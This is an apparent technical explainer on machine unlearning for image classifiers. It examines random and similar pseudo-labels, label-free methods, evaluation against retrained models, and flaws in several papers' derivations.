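# Machine unlearning with pseudo-labels or without labels, and its combination with other unlearning objectives

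## What is machine unlearning, and where do labels enter it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask for their data to be deleted, but deleting a record from a database doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also lists other uses, including removing the influence of examples planted by an attacker, mislabeled examples and outdated data.

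The examples to remove make up the forget set, and all the other training examples make up the retain set. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set gives the retrained model, the field's standard of comparison. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, the same data can yield many slightly different models. *Learning to Unlearn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an unlearning procedure as exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch on the retain set would.

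Retraining meets that definition trivially, but it requires a full training run for every deletion request. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model's weights, aiming to bring it close to the retrained model. Methods that use pseudo-labels or no labels are approximate, and they generally come without a guarantee.

### Three tasks

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from image classifiers, networks that assign an image to one of K classes. Experiments repeatedly use two benchmarks, CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes grouped into twenty superclasses.

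Researchers study three unlearning tasks, which differ in what the forget set contains. In class forgetting, it contains every example of one class. In subclass forgetting, it contains one part of a class, such as all the rockets within a CIFAR-20 superclass of vehicles. In random forgetting, also called instance forgetting, it contains examples picked at random from all classes. This task most closely resembles a deletion request from an individual.

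The retrained model behaves differently from task to task. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measured this with ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. After retraining without CIFAR-100's rocket class, the model classified 0% of the rockets correctly, because it had never been trained on that label. When the rockets were a subclass of vehicles, accuracy on them was 10.7%. Accuracy was 91.5% for the "sea" subclass of CIFAR-20, presumably because the natural scenes that remained in the superclass look much like the sea. It was 94.1% for 100 random CIFAR-10 images, since a model can recognise a cat in a photograph it wasn't trained on.

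### What counts as success

Papers usually report forget accuracy (accuracy on the forget set), retain accuracy (accuracy on the retained data or classes), the result of a membership inference attack, and runtime. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, warn that forget accuracy "should not be minimized blindly", and their main measure is its absolute distance from the retrained model's forget accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their retrained ResNet-18 scored 0% on a forgotten class, 26.6% on a forgotten subclass and 92.1% on forgotten single examples, so a method that scored 0% on the single examples would be about 92 points off.

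Pushing a model's performance on the forgotten data below that of the retrained model is called over-forgetting. It can expose the data it was supposed to hide, which papers call the Streisand effect. Foster and colleagues repeat an example from Chundawat and colleagues in which a model recognises other aircraft but calls a Boeing a mushroom. The model has learned a conspicuous wrong answer instead of forgetting the Boeing, so an observer can tell that someone tampered with it.

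A membership inference attack (MIA) uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, describe the version that both of their papers use. A logistic regression classifies examples as seen or unseen from the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. The score is the share of the forget set classified as seen. Here, too, the target is the score of a model retrained without the forget set, not zero. In the 2023 random-forgetting experiment, the retrained ResNet-18 had an MIA score of 74.2% because it was confident about the forget-set images, although it had never trained on them. Random relabelling, which fine-tunes on randomly drawn labels, lowered the MIA score to 25.2% and forget accuracy to 59.0%. These low numbers may suggest thorough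 forgetting, but both are far from what a model trained without those images would produce.

Other papers have the attacker distinguish forget examples from held-out ones, so the target is 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) prefers balanced accuracy on this task because a success rate on the forget set alone is hard to interpret once it crosses the chance level. Such attacks can also show that an unlearning method has made membership easier to detect. Vahedifar and colleagues deleted single CIFAR-10 examples from a small convolutional network and computed the probability that a per-example attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. This probability was 66.8% for the original model and 87.4% after SalUn, a method that trains selected weights on random labels.

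The reference point for retain accuracy is less obvious. In Foster and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 retrained without the rocket class scored 72.8% on the retained classes, against 76.3% for the original model. An unlearning method can therefore score higher than the retrained model, and few users would object if it did. Runtime is the only measure on which a method has to beat retraining. In the same setting, retraining took 1,805 seconds and their method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), took about 120. An older technique, Fisher Forgetting, took 28,744 seconds, far longer than the retraining it was meant to avoid.

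Some papers reduce the comparison to one number. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the Average Gap, the mean absolute difference from the retrained model across forget, retain and test accuracy and the MIA score. By contrast, *Unlearning Comparator* (2025) marks forget accuracy as "lower is better", even though it calls the retrained model a gold standard. This marking is right for class forgetting but wrong for random forgetting.

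The retrained model is an imperfect standard for judging unlearning. *Validity-Gated Evaluation* points out that it reflects a single training recipe and that the retained data may contain information correlated with the forget set. An unlearned model can also match the retrained model's outputs while its internal representations still contain traces of the forget set, which *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) measures separately.

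### Where the label enters the update

For each input a classifier computes K raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training compares these probabilities with a target distribution y. An ordinary label gives a one-hot target, with a 1 at the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. A soft target spreads the probability over several classes. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) defines label smoothing as a mix of the one-hot target and a uniform distribution. With ten classes and a mixing weight of 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. In every case the loss is the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ.

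*A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) works out how this loss changes with the logits. Substituting the softmax into the loss, and using the fact that the targets sum to one, gives

L = −Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to zᵢ is −yᵢ. The derivative of the second is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ again. So

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

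The gradient at the logits is the prediction minus the target y. To get the gradient for the weights, the chain rule multiplies this difference by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, which depend only on the input and the current weights. The label therefore enters only through y, and changing y changes the weight update.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the model gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient:

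| Target | Gradient (cat, dog, truck) | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|
| True label, cat | −0.10, 0.07, 0.03 | Cat rises a little |
| Wrong label, dog | 0.90, −0.93, 0.03 | Cat falls sharply, dog rises sharply |
| Uniform, ⅓ each | 0.57, −0.26, −0.30 | Cat falls, both others rise |

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method that uses the label. It keeps the true label as the target but reverses the training step. *CE-U* (2025) notes that its signal is weakest where the model is most confident, because p − y, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, is then close to zero. Pseudo-label methods instead use ordinary gradient descent and replace the true label with a different target.

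In semi-supervised learning, a model labels unlabelled data with its own confident predictions and trains on the result. These pseudo-labels are meant to be correct. *Learning with Unlearning* uses them alongside its deletion procedure. After deployment, a small memory learns from the model's predictions on incoming data, but only from those above a confidence threshold. In unlearning, the substitute label is usually meant to be wrong, because it is used to move the model's prediction away from the example's true class. But a retrained model still scores 94% on random examples, so a target that is always wrong pushes the predictions too far.

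Choosing a deliberately wrong label for an example requires knowing its true label. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) draws its random labels uniformly from every class except the true one. *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025) uses "similar labels", the classes whose predicted probability is closest to that of the true class, so it also needs the true label. Soft targets do not necessarily remove this requirement. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) trains the model's predictions on each batch of forget examples towards its average prediction on held-out images. It chooses those images so that their class counts match the batch, which requires the labels of the forget examples.

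Drawing random labels from all K classes removes the need to know which label to exclude, but on average one draw in K matches the true label. The baseline that *Deep Unlearn* (2024) calls successive random labels draws labels this way and redraws them at every epoch (a full pass through the data).

### When labels are missing

Labels can be unavailable for several reasons. Annotation is expensive, so many models learn from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Agnostic Forgetting*, add that privacy rules may make labels unavailable at the time of unlearning, even when the model was trained on fully labelled data. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* describes a company that wants to remove a catalogue of copyrighted images from a model to be legally safe, without knowing whether the images were ever in the training data. Nobody has labelled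 such a catalogue for the model's classes. The same paper mentions semi-supervised models, whose pseudo-labels a developer may prefer not to rely on again.

The model's own top prediction can replace a missing label. This would often work for ordinary training images. In the 2023 random-forgetting experiment, for example, the original ResNet-18 classified 95.3% of the forget set correctly. The prediction is much less reliable for the copyright catalogue, where an image may belong to none of the classes.

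Besides labels for the data to be forgotten, an unlearning method may need the retained inputs, their labels, or one earlier pass over the full training data, which the developer can then delete. Calling a method "label-free" therefore gives little information about its other requirements.

| Method | Forget labels | Retain inputs | Retain labels | Earlier pass over all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
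| Random wrong labels (*Gradient Concentration*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Successive random labels (*Deep Unlearn*) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reference-guided (Mirlach and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but labelled held-out data |
| SSD (Foster and colleagues, 2023) | Yes | No | No | Yes, with labels |
| Loss-free SSD (Foster and colleagues, 2024) | No | No | No | Yes, without labels |
| Label-Agnostic Forgetting (Shen and colleagues) | No | Yes | Optional | No |

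Successive random labels and Label-Agnostic Forgetting do not need labels for the forget set, but a developer who has deleted the training set cannot run either method. Loss-free SSD needs only unlabelled forget inputs when the unlearning request arrives, but it also relies on weight statistics saved from the earlier pass. None of the six methods is strictly zero-shot, which would mean using only the trained model and the forget set.

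That strict setting limits what unlearning can achieve. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) illustrates this with a learner that places its decision threshold at the smallest positive example it has seen. A training set with positive examples at 3, 5 and 9 and another with positive examples at 3, 8 and 9 both produce a threshold of 3. Retraining without the 3 gives a threshold of 5 on the first set and 8 on the second. The unlearning procedure receives the same inputs in both cases (the threshold 3 and the example 3), so it must behave identically and cannot be close to both retrained thresholds.

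They prove a general version and apply it to the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. For this classifier, no useful forget-only procedure can stay within a fixed distance of retraining across all datasets and deletion requests. Storing more information during training avoids this limit. For threshold learners on n examples from a domain of N points, ordinary training stores about log(N/n) bits about the data, while supporting deletions of up to m examples takes on the order of m times as many.

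These are worst-case results over all datasets, so they do not show that forget-only unlearning fails on any particular neural network, and large networks memorise much of their training data. Practical results have been consistent with them, though. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that an earlier zero-shot method could remove whole classes but not random examples spread across them.

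## How does training on random labels make a model forget?

In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) proposed random relabelling to "muddy the model's understanding" of the forget set. To make a model forget a class, they give every example in the class a random wrong label, then train the model for a few more epochs on these examples and the retain set, which keeps its true labels. To make it forget single examples, they replace each one with a few copies that have random wrong labels.

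The name "amnesiac unlearning" has been used for two different methods. Graves and colleagues call relabelling "Unlearning" and use "Amnesiac Unlearning" for another method in the same paper, which never changes a label. In that method, the developer stores the weight updates from training batches and later subtracts the updates that came from batches containing forget examples. The name has since come to mean relabelling. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) describes amnesiac unlearning as training on random labels followed by repair on retained data.

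In the original experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 classified very few of the target images correctly within two epochs of relabelling and almost none after five, while its accuracy on the other data stayed high. A model that only continued training on the remaining data still classified about 40% of the target images correctly after ten epochs. Graves and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on a set of individual examples and measured its recall, the share of them it identified as training data. Recall fell from 0.975 to 0 after one epoch of relabelling, whereas continued training took three epochs. These comparisons show that relabelling is fast, but none includes a model trained from scratch without the examples, so they don't show whether relabelling makes the model forget more than retraining would.

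### The average of many random labels

The gradient at the logits is p − y, the prediction minus the target, and the cross-entropy is linear in y. If the label is random, averaging over the draws therefore just replaces y with its mean:

E[L] = −Σᵢ E[yᵢ] log pᵢ

E[∂L/∂zᵢ] = pᵢ − E[yᵢ]

*Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) formally defines a rule that draws the random label uniformly from the K − 1 wrong classes. If the true class is c, then E[y_c] = 0 because c is never drawn, and each wrong class has a mean of 1/(K − 1). On average, training on these labels is therefore equivalent to training on a soft target with those values.

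If the label is drawn uniformly from all K classes instead, the average target is the uniform distribution, which assigns 1/K to every class, including the true one.

Take ten classes and a model that gives a cat picture a probability of 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each other class. With labels from the wrong classes only, the average gradient is 0.91 − 0 = 0.91 at the cat logit and 0.01 − 1/9, or about −0.10, at each of the others. Gradient descent lowers the cat logit sharply and raises the other nine a little. A single draw looks rougher. If the label happens to be "dog", the gradient is −0.99 at dog and +0.01 at the eight remaining wrong classes. The cat logit gets the same push every time, while the pushes on the wrong classes even out only over many draws. (A developer could avoid this noise by training on the soft target directly.)

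The table shows the average gradient as forgetting proceeds, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Each cell lists the gradient at the true logit first, then at each of the other logits.

| Current probability of the true class | Labels from wrong classes only | Labels from all ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.91, −0.10 | 0.81, −0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50, −0.06 | 0.40, −0.04 |
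| 0.10 | 0.10, −0.01 | 0, 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01, −0.001 | −0.09, 0.01 |

If the random labels are drawn from all ten classes, the gradient reaches zero when the model gives each class a probability of 1/10. If the true class's probability falls below 1/10, the gradient pushes it back up. When the labels are drawn only from the wrong classes, the gradient keeps pushing the true class's probability down, weakening as that probability approaches zero.

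Tang and Khanna (2025) write in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* that random labels aim at random guessing, whereas gradient ascent encourages misclassification. This is right when the labels are drawn from all K classes, but labels drawn only from the wrong classes also lead to misclassification if training goes on long enough. The choice between the two matters less as K grows. With a hundred classes, drawing only wrong labels gives each wrong class a target probability of 0.0101, compared with 0.01 when drawing from all classes. With two classes, drawing only wrong labels flips the label every time and trains the model to be certain of the wrong answer, whereas drawing from both classes gives each a target probability of 0.5.

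### Redrawn labels and fixed labels

The averaging argument holds for a single example only if its label keeps changing. The random-label baseline in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) gives each forget example a new label in every iteration, and Tang and Khanna describe drawing new labels every epoch. Other implementations draw labels only once. For example, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, build the relabelled forget set before the first epoch and keep it.

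With a fixed label, the target for a particular cat image is a one-hot vector on, say, truck, and the loss is lowest when the model classifies that image as a truck with full confidence. Large networks can learn to do this. *Deep Unlearn* cites earlier work in which they easily fitted randomly labelled data, which they can do only by memorising it. An unlearned model that fitted its new labels this well would have memorised the images it was supposed to forget.

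The network probably doesn't memorize fixed random labels at once. Many cat images with different labels look alike to it at first, so their gradients largely average out to the same soft target. To fit the labels exactly, the network has to tell the individual images apart, and a short run may end before it does. Graves and colleagues insert several copies of single examples, which has a similar effect. Five copies of an image with five different wrong labels amount to a soft target of 1/5 on each of those classes.

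### No natural stopping point

Yu and colleagues state in a proposition that a method with access only to the forget set is prone to severe over-forgetting, meaning that it frequently leaves the true-class probability of a forget example below the retrained model's by more than a small tolerance. Their proof uses random relabelling as its example. Under any wrong label, the gradient at the true logit is p_c, the true-class probability, so every step pushes p_c towards zero. A retrained model usually keeps some probability on the true class because it has seen other examples of that class, but the loss does not depend on that level.

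This is more an argument about direction than a theorem, because "frequently" isn't quantified and a developer who stops training early enough will under-forget. How strongly the argument applies also depends on the task. A probability near zero is about right for a forgotten class, but even the uniform target is much too low for randomly chosen forget examples.

Foster and colleagues illustrate the danger with a classifier of points in a plane. Training it only on a single forget point with a false label wrecked the whole decision boundary, whereas retraining without that point hardly moved the boundary if the point lay deep inside its class.

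Training on retained data counteracts the random labels, because the other cats still have the label "cat" and push the cat probability back up for similar pictures. The net effect depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and the weights of the two losses, and nothing ensures that it matches the result of retraining. Yu and colleagues tested random relabelling with retained data on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, using forget sets concentrated in a few classes. The method forgot too much on Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, with 10% of the data to forget: forget accuracy was 18.5%, against 25.6% for retraining. It forgot too little on CIFAR-10 with 40% to forget, where forget accuracy was 72.4%, against 65.9% for retraining.

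Their own method, FaLW, adds a reference point. For each forget example it takes the model's current probability p for the true class, along with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that probability on held-out images of the same class, and computes

z = (p − μ) / σ

When z is high, the model is still more confident on that example than on unseen images, and the weight of the example's forgetting loss rises towards 2. The weight falls towards 0 when z is very negative. Forget accuracy in the two settings was 25.7% and 65.6%, within 0.3 points of retraining. Training on wrong labels therefore doesn't have to cause over-forgetting, but the correction requires true labels for both the forget set and the held-out images.

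### How far relabelling overshoots

Foster and colleagues made VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, forget 100 random CIFAR-10 images by relabelling them and then fine-tuning on retained data. The resulting model classified 51.3% of the forgotten images correctly, against 91.0% for a model retrained without them, and its MIA score was 13.1% against 78.9%. Accuracy on other images hardly changed (86.8% against 87.7%), so fine-tuning preserved the model's general ability but did not bring its results on the forgotten images up to the retrained model's level. The original model, with no unlearning, was closer to the retrained model on both forgotten-image accuracy (92.0%) and MIA score (70.1%).

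The low attack score is consistent with the training target. The attack relies on the entropy of the model's predictions, and training on random labels raises that entropy by spreading probability over many classes. As a result, the attack classifies relabelled images as unseen far more often than it does images the model has never seen.

Results for a vision transformer (ViT), a network built on the attention mechanism of language models, show how much the task matters:

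| Forget set | Forget accuracy, relabelled | Forget accuracy, retrained | MIA, relabelled | MIA, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket class of CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Rocket subclass of CIFAR-20 | 0.8% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images | 73.5% | 98.8% | 10.4% | 91.8% |

Relabelling gives the same accuracy on the forget set as retraining when the remaining training data no longer contains the forgotten label. If the retrained model can still predict some of the forgotten examples' labels from the remaining data, relabelling pushes accuracy below the retrained model's.

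*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found a related pattern when it sorted forget sets by memorisation, which is roughly how much the model's prediction for an example depends on having trained on it. Several methods did worse on highly memorised forget sets, but random relabelling and SalUn did better. A likely reason is that a model retrained without such examples no longer predicts their labels, so training towards wrong labels brings the unlearned model closer to the retrained one. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) searched for the forget sets that are hardest to unlearn. On those from CIFAR-10, methods without relabelling often followed the trend of the retrained model, while relabelling methods departed from it markedly. This sensitivity to the choice of examples may also help explain why *Deep Unlearn*, which compared 18 methods, found that successive random labels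 performed inconsistently across datasets.

### Which features remain

Accuracy and attack scores measure only a model's outputs. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) ask whether an unlearned model also relies on the same input features as a retrained one. They prove that two models with identical outputs can start to give different outputs after a single gradient step on their final layers if their underlying features differ.

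Their theoretical example is a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input contains two kinds of evidence:

- The shortcut is a number equal to c·y, so it gives away the label in every example.
- The core feature is the product of two signs, z₁z₂. It equals y in the retain set and −y in the forget set.

The forget set makes up a fraction ε of the data, which can be arbitrarily small. Dolgova and colleagues scale the signs so that the two groups' effects on the core feature cancel exactly, so a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, nothing cancels the core feature. The weights that carry it reinforce each other's growth, and in a long retraining run it outgrows the shortcut completely. To match the retrained model, the original model would therefore have to learn a feature it never had.

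Random relabelling doesn't get there. In their analysis the labels come from both classes, so the average target is an even split, and training drives the network's raw output on forget examples to zero. On these examples the shortcut and the core feature point in opposite directions. The network can therefore reach zero by weakening the shortcut and building up the core feature until the two cancel. There the gradient vanishes, with the shortcut still in place. If strength is the variance of a feature's response over the data, the ratio of shortcut to core feature tends to

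(1 − ε) / 2ε

The shortcut ends up 4.5 times as strong as the core feature when 10% of the data is to be forgotten, and nearly 50 times as strong when 1% is. Under retraining, this ratio tends to zero.

Fine-tuning on the retain set at the same time does not fix this. Both features grow without bound, but the random labels still force them to cancel on the forget examples, so their ratio approaches the same value. Gradient ascent does eventually reach the retrained model's ratio, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

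The result depends on drawing labels from both classes. If the rule drew only wrong labels, every forget label would be flipped and would agree with the core feature. In the same equations, these flipped labels weaken the shortcut and strengthen the core feature with no point of balance, so the ratio goes to zero, as in retraining. Flipping works here because the retrained network relies on the core feature and confidently gives forget examples the opposite label, which makes an even split between the classes the wrong target.

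Dolgova and colleagues used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-100, with one class removed from each of the twenty superclasses. Random relabelling did fairly well by the usual measures, with a forget accuracy of 0.4% against 0.0% for retraining and a test accuracy of 65.1% against 70.8%. They then compared features by collecting the main patterns of response that recur across 20 retrained models and measuring how much of them was missing from the unlearned models, where 0 means nothing was missing. They measured this on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, and also trained a new final layer to classify the flowers with the rest of each network frozen.

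| Model | Missing retrained features | Accuracy on Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Original, before unlearning | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set only | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Random relabelling | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Random relabelling had the largest discrepancy and the lowest accuracy of the eight methods. ViT-Tiny moved away from the original model and lost features that both the original and the retrained models had, whereas the network in the theory fails by staying too close to the original. The random labels caused only part of the 14.8-point loss, because fine-tuning on the retain set, which involves no wrong labels, already accounted for 10.7 points.

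Dolgova and colleagues tested whether missing features caused the loss of accuracy in SalUn, which also trains on random labels. Adding the features that the retrained model had and SalUn's frozen representation lacked recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not. The direction of the error also varies with the setting. When they removed one class from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, most of the unlearned models stayed close to the original model, as in the theoretical example.

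## Which wrong label should a forgotten example get?

Random relabelling gives a cat picture the label "truck" as often as the label "dog". A model retrained without any cats would probably choose "dog" more often, because it has to put every cat picture into one of the nine remaining classes and will tend to pick the class whose training images look most like the picture. If so, "dog" is the better pseudo-label, because it matches the retrained model's prediction.

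In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) looked at where a retrained model places images of a class it has never seen. The images were scattered among the other classes, mostly near the edges of those classes' clusters, and the model assigned most of them to particular classes rather than random ones. They argue that fine-tuning on random labels also randomly shifts the boundaries between retained classes, which harms performance on the retained data.

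Relabeling a forgotten example as a similar class also requires a smaller change to the model. Suppose the original model gives a cat picture a probability of 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.01 for truck. The gap between two classes' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so training has to close a gap of log(0.90/0.07), or about 2.55, to make the model answer "dog", and a gap of about 4.50 to make it answer "truck".

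### Finding the nearest class

Boundary Shrink, one of two methods in *Boundary Unlearning*, finds the nearest class by altering the image:

1. Compute how the loss for the true label y changes with each pixel of the image x, using the original weights w₀.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y, w₀)).
3. Run the original model on x′ and take its top prediction as the pseudo-label.
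4. Fine-tune the model on the unaltered image x with this pseudo-label.

The first two steps are a standard adversarial attack, which normally keeps ε small so that people don't notice the change. Here the altered image is only used to find a label, so ε can be large and one step is enough. But a large step in a fixed direction may not cross the closest boundary, and too short a step leaves the prediction at "cat". *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) instead searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses a boundary.

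The second method, Boundary Expanding, assigns forgotten examples to a new "shadow" class instead of an existing one. It adds an output for this class to the network, fine-tunes the network to predict it on the forget set, and then deletes the output. By then the true class's score has dropped, so the model's prediction depends on the scores of the other classes.

Reading a similar class off the original model's scores takes much less computation than searching for one. In *CovarNav*, Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues use the wrong class with the largest logit, and report that this works at least as well as Boundary Shrink's search for forgetting a class of CIFAR-10 or of VGGFace2, a set of face photographs. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule in a method called UNSC, which also restricts the weight updates to directions that barely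 affect the retained classes. If the original model already misclassifies an image, the rule picks that same wrong class as the pseudo-label, so training on it changes little.

UNSC comes with an argument that its pseudo-labels cause forgetting. Let e be the share of the forget set on which the unlearned model disagrees with the true label, d the share on which it disagrees with the pseudo-label, and s the share on which the two labels coincide. The paper derives

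e ≥ d − s

This inequality is wrong. A model that still gives every true label has e = 0, and if every pseudo-label is false, then d = 1 and s = 0, which gives 0 ≥ 1. To get a correct version, consider how the model can still give an example its true label. Either it hasn't adopted the pseudo-label, or the two labels are the same. So 1 − e ≤ d + s, and therefore

e ≥ 1 − d − s

If every pseudo-label is false and the model predicts the pseudo-label for 95% of the forget set, it misclassifies at least 95% of the set. This holds for any false label, so the corrected argument gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "truck" as the pseudo-label.

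### Similar Labels

*Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* applies the idea to quantised networks, which store each weight in only a few bits. Its authors expect these networks to be especially sensitive to the noise from random labels. Their rule, Similar Labels, picks the wrong class whose probability is closest to that of the true class. In the example picture, the probability of dog is 0.83 below that of cat, and the probability of truck is 0.89 below, so the label is "dog". Whenever the true class has the highest probability, the rule picks the second most probable class.

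However, the method recomputes the labels at every epoch. Suppose that after some training the model gives the picture 0.05 for cat, 0.80 for dog and 0.06 for truck. Truck is now the class closest to cat, so the label switches from "dog" to "truck" just as the model has learned to predict "dog".

The paper justifies the rule by incorrectly claiming that when two classes have similar probabilities, the gradients for their labels point in nearly the same direction. The gradient at the logits is p − y, so if a model gives cat and dog 0.5 each, the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5) for the label "cat" and (0.5, −0.5) for "dog", which are exact opposites. For the example picture, the cosine between the gradients is −0.98 for "cat" and "dog" and −0.58 for "cat" and "truck" (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). The cosines are the same for gradients with respect to the weights of the network's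 last layer. Similar Labels may still work well, but the paper's claim doesn't explain why.

### Labels that are not the nearest

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MeGU*, deliberately avoid the most similar class. They argue that a label too close to the original can leave the model's representation of an image almost unchanged. They also point out that classifiers are overconfident, so the second most likely class is often the same for nearly every image of a class, and training on it teaches the model one conspicuous mistake.

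MeGU measures similarity between classes with a multimodal model, which accepts both images and text. For ten sample images from each class, it prompts the model to answer true or false to whether the image shows each of the other classes. It averages the confidence scores to form a similarity matrix. For each forget example, MeGU sets the true class's probability to zero in the classifier's output, multiplies the result by this matrix and ranks the classes by score. It then uses the class 30% of the way down the list as the wrong label.

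On CIFAR-10 that is the third class, but on CIFAR-100 it is the thirtieth, which is hardly similar. Wang and colleagues found in tests on CIFAR-100 that the most similar labels did hinder forgetting, and they recommend a position between 20% and 30%. They ran those tests with a deliberately low learning rate that left forgetting incomplete, so the finding may not apply to full-strength training. The ranking formula also removes the true class only from the classifier's probabilities, not from the final ranking, so "cat" can reappear as a label for a cat image because dogs resemble cats.

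Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, choose labels by their expected effect on the retained data. Their method, ZS-PAG, relies on an influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more. If the example x with pseudo-label ỹ gains a small weight ε, the loss on the retained data changes by about

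−ε · ∇L_retain · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, ỹ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. ZS-PAG starts from a random label vector and adjusts it to lower the estimated retained loss. Left alone, this search could simply return the true label, so a penalty keeps the vector away from it. Since the method has no access to the retained data, it alters forget images until the original model assigns them to other classes, and uses these as stand-ins.

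The derivation has a sign problem. It sets ε to −1/N, the value for removing one of N examples, but ZS-PAG trains on the pseudo-labelled example, which corresponds to a positive ε. Taken literally, the formula would select labels that harm performance on the retained data. The reported experiments show improvements, so the code may differ from the formula.

| Rule | Label for the example cat picture | Reads the true label? |
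|---|---|---|
| Random wrong class | Each of the nine with equal probability | Yes |
| Boundary Shrink | Probably dog, depending on the pixels and ε | Yes |
| Boundary Expanding | A temporary eleventh class | No |
| Largest wrong score (CovarNav, UNSC) | Dog | Yes |
| Similar Labels | Dog at first | Yes |
| MeGU | Third-ranked class, depending on the similarity matrix | Yes |
| ZS-PAG | A vector found by optimisation | Yes |

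If a developer uses the model's top prediction in place of a missing true label, the second-ranked class becomes the pseudo-label. When the top prediction is wrong, the second-ranked class may well be the true one, and the model would then train on the correct label of an example it was supposed to forget.

### Random and similar labels compared

The ZS-PAG experiments compare random labels with Boundary Unlearning, but do not specify which of its two variants was used. Both methods trained only on the forget set, which consisted of one or more whole classes. The table gives accuracy on test images of the retained classes. Facescrub is a set of celebrity photographs.

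| Dataset and network | Original model | Random labels | Boundary Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG | 95.5% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 83.8% | 80.7% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 73.3% | 66.6% | 69.5% |
| Facescrub, ResNet | 96.2% | 78.7% | 77.2% |

Only the CIFAR-100 difference looks substantial, since the SVHN results varied by more than six points between runs. In the earlier UNSC experiments, Boundary Unlearning beat random labels on CIFAR-100 (36.8% against 24.6%), CIFAR-10 (87.2% against 82.9%) and SVHN (81.0% against 75.9%), but did far worse on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images (72.7% against 91.5%).

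The methods in these comparisons differ in their training settings as well as their labels. The UNSC paper also reports a test that changes only the labels and keeps the restriction on weight updates. Replacing random labels with the runner-up label raised accuracy on the retained classes from 92.71% to 93.09% on CIFAR-10, a gain about as large as the variation between runs, and by 1.93 points on FashionMNIST. ZS-PAG's optimised labels gained between 1.77 and 3.27 points over random labels on CIFAR-10, depending on how many stand-in images it used.

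The choice of label therefore seems to help a little when a model must forget whole classes, but protecting the retained data helps much more. On SVHN, Chen and colleagues kept the labels random but restricted the weight updates, which raised retained accuracy from 80.4% to 95.0%.

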